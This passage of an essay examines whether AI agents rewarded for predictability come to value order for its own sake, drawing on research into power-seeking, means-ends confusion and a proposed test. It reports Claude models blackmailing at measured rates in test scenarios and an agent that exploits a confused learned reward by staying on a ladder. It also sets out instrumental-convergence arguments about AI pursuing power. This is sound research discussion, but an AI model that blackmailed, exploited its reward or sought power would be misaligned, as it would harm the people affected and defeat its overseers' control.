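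Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well as it had with 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, the rate was 19 percent. The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered much more than their setting.

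Training on scenarios close to the test could also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Training one model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the environments used in that training also targeted harmless behaviour, which makes the result less relevant to the third premise. The new rewards supported what the model had learned, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner had to keep its behaviour with nothing to support it.

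Kutasov and colleagues' method generalized, but it seems to be an exception. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts describe ordinary demonstrations of good behaviour as a poor way to change a model broadly.

If rewards for predictability work in the same way, they should transfer badly, because such a reward is only a number, with no description of what the agent should care about or why. A language model rewarded for its own confidence would then learn to write confident answers to maths problems but would have no particular wish for an orderly world. The analogy is loose, though. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used written examples for training, not rewards, and a small game-playing network may generalize quite differently from a language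 model trained on much of the internet.

### Why almost any planner benefits from order

Agents with no interest in predictability for its own sake still have good reasons to seek it. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 82 percent of the time, but if that rate drops to 95 percent, the plan succeeds only 36 percent of the time. An agent that can correct its mistakes along the way will lose less, but it will still lose something, whatever the plan is for.

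Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this precise. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries the agent can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set. Since nobody knows the agent's goals in advance, he draws them at random, without favouring any outcome, and asks which situation such an agent would choose.

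Two machines each have a red, a green and a blue button. On the first, each button always produces its own colour. On the second, it does so 90 percent of the time and produces each of the other colours 5 percent of the time. With the first machine, the agent can choose any lottery, meaning any set of probabilities for the three colours. With the second, each colour's probability must be between 5 and 90 percent. The second machine's lotteries therefore all lie strictly inside the set the first one offers, and Tarsney proves that any agent that maximizes its expected utility and isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will then prefer the larger set.

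If the agent values its favourite colour at 1 and the others at 0, the unreliable machine is worth 0.9, so the agent should accept up to a 10 percent risk of getting nothing in order to use the reliable machine.

Information has a similar effect. Tarsney shows that free information can't shrink an agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent that earns 1 point for each correct guess of the next observation would average 1 point per guess in the pattern room once it knew the string, but only 1/6 in the dice room.

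None of this makes order useful in itself. An agent in the pattern room gains nothing from knowing the string if it can't bet or otherwise use that knowledge. An agent in the dark room has only one lottery to choose from while it stays there, which is also how Tarsney describes death. Nearly every planner wants reliable effects and usable information, so the most predictable room can also be one of the least useful.

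Tarsney also proves that no ranking of situations by power can always predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent, leaving the others at 8.3 percent each. An agent that dislikes a single outcome and is happy with all the others will choose the first option, which makes it certain to be satisfied, compared with a 92 percent chance under the second. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of that outcome instead of 11 percent.

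He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, one useful for a very wide range of ends, but that the claim may have little predictive value. It is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. It may help very little in predicting what an AI will do in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

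Thorstad is more sceptical. He separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

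Thorstad also criticizes the best-known formal result on the subject, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that an agent tends to have more power in states that leave more options open. They shuffle the agent's rewards among the possible states and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. An agent that values being shut down at 3, and the best states in two other rooms at 2 and 1, will choose to shut down. Under most shuffles of those numbers, it would choose something else. Thorstad replies that the agent acts on its own values, not shuffled versions, so the count is little evidence of what it will do.

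His other example replaces the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The same method of counting implies that most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. This may seem absurd because the states in Dreamland are all much alike. If so, the number of states was not a good guide to an agent's choices in the shut-down example either.

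Fourie (2025) takes a third position in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applying Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which a thing is necessary only given some end. A saw, for example, has to be hard if it is to cut wood. Designers and users impose an AI system's ends from outside, and if the system pursues those ends over a long time, certain conditions become necessary for reaching them. Fourie concludes that people should expect and manage instrumental goals rather than treat them as faults that engineers could remove.

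The dispute is mostly about how far agents would go, and both Tarsney and Thorstad accept that some things help with many goals. Applied to predictability, even that modest claim casts doubt on the fifth premise. If reliable surroundings are useful to nearly every planner, then an agent that seeks them, protects them and gives up other things for them may well value them only as a means to another goal.

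### How a means turns into an end

The reward function itself can also conflate means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that slight conflation is enough to cause misalignment. In their three-state example, an agent in the common state gets no reward, and if it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

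One could imagine the instrumental state as a quiet room where a robot has to prepare before it can do a rare and valuable job. Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. If the robot always moves on, it spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so its average reward per step is

(−1 + 100) / 102 = 0.97.

If it stays in the quiet room forever, its average reward is −1, the worst possible. But the quiet room has a very high value, meaning total reward to come, because the job is one step away. The table gives values relative to the common state. Its last column shows a reward function that is 97 percent true reward and 3 percent value.

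| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet room | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Job done | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the mixed reward, a robot that always moves on averages (1.9 + 100.0) / 102, or 1.0 per step. A robot that stays in the quiet room averages 1.9, so it will stay there and never do the job. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 2 percent of value is enough to cause this.

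Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward becomes the worst under the true one if M is large enough and ε small enough. They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can only rarely reach high-reward states, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. Orderly surroundings could easily meet the second condition, since they are useful for many purposes and an agent can often stay in them.

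The confusion can come from the people who train the agent. Many systems learn a reward function from human choices between short recordings of behaviour. People tend to prefer a recording that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under one model of such choices, a standard method applied to single steps learns the value function and uses it as the reward. An agent trained in a similar way on Montezuma's Revenge had to get past a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward was high when it was close to success.

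Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same risk in their boulder task. If the caregiver gave the reward as soon as the learner moved the boulder, the learner would mistake moving boulders for the goal. Similarly, if a trainer prefers recordings in which a robot's bench is tidy, because tidy benches usually lead to good work, the robot could learn to tidy all day.

The proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They also describe what the reward favours, so the second premise still applies, and an agent trained on a confused reward may not have that reward as its goal. But the example weakens any argument that predictability must remain only a means because it started as one.

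### A test that could settle it

A convincing experiment would have to remove the reward, make order no longer useful, and then test what the agent will give up for order. One could begin by training some agents on a reward for low surprise and others, in the same environment, on an ordinary task alone. The second group is a control, since order may have been useful in training. If both groups later prefer order equally, the intrinsic reward didn't produce the preference.

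After training, the experimenters remove the reward for low surprise and offer every agent two new rooms where it can earn tokens. In one, the lights and sounds follow a pattern the agent has had time to learn. In the other, they are random. Tokens must be equally frequent and equally hard to collect, and the agent's actions must work equally well in both rooms. Otherwise, an agent that wanted only tokens would have a reason to prefer the orderly room. The rooms should swap places between trials, and some patterns should be of a kind the agent never encountered in training.

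The experimenters then increase the number of tokens the random room gives until the agent chooses each room half the time. If that happens when the orderly room gives 10 tokens a visit and the random room gives 12, the agent gives up 2 tokens for predictability each time it chooses the orderly room. The experimenters could also test whether it spends tokens to shut out noise.

| Result | Likely explanation |
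|---|---|
| The agent pays nothing when the rooms are equally useful | Predictability was a means |
| It pays at first but stops as it learns that the rooms are equal | An old value estimate |
| It pays only for the patterns it met in training | A learned correlate, such as a certain look |
| It keeps paying, for new patterns too, and pays more than the comparison agents | Some evidence of a terminal goal |

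Timing is a problem because freezing the weights leaves habits in place, while continuing training with tokens as the only reward will push the agent to stop spending them, whether or not the preference was terminal. In the earlier example, the outdated value of the workshop would fall from 200 to under 0.01 after 10,000 steps, but that much training might also remove a terminal goal.

The best way around this is to use an agent that can learn from recent experience while its weights stay fixed. It could then discover, without training that alters its goals, that the two rooms give the same reward. An agent that plans with a separate world model would also work, if the experimenters let the world model keep learning and froze the part that ranks outcomes. For a simple agent with only a value function, the question may have no clear answer, because such an agent doesn't represent its goals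 separately from its expectations.

Some existing experiments contain parts of this test. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed a reward and observed what happened next, but their learners never had to choose between orderly and disorderly surroundings. Agents in the maze with the noisy room had that kind of choice, but they were still receiving their novelty bonus. Language models may be the easiest systems to test fully, because an experimenter can tell a model in one sentence that two tasks carry the same reward.
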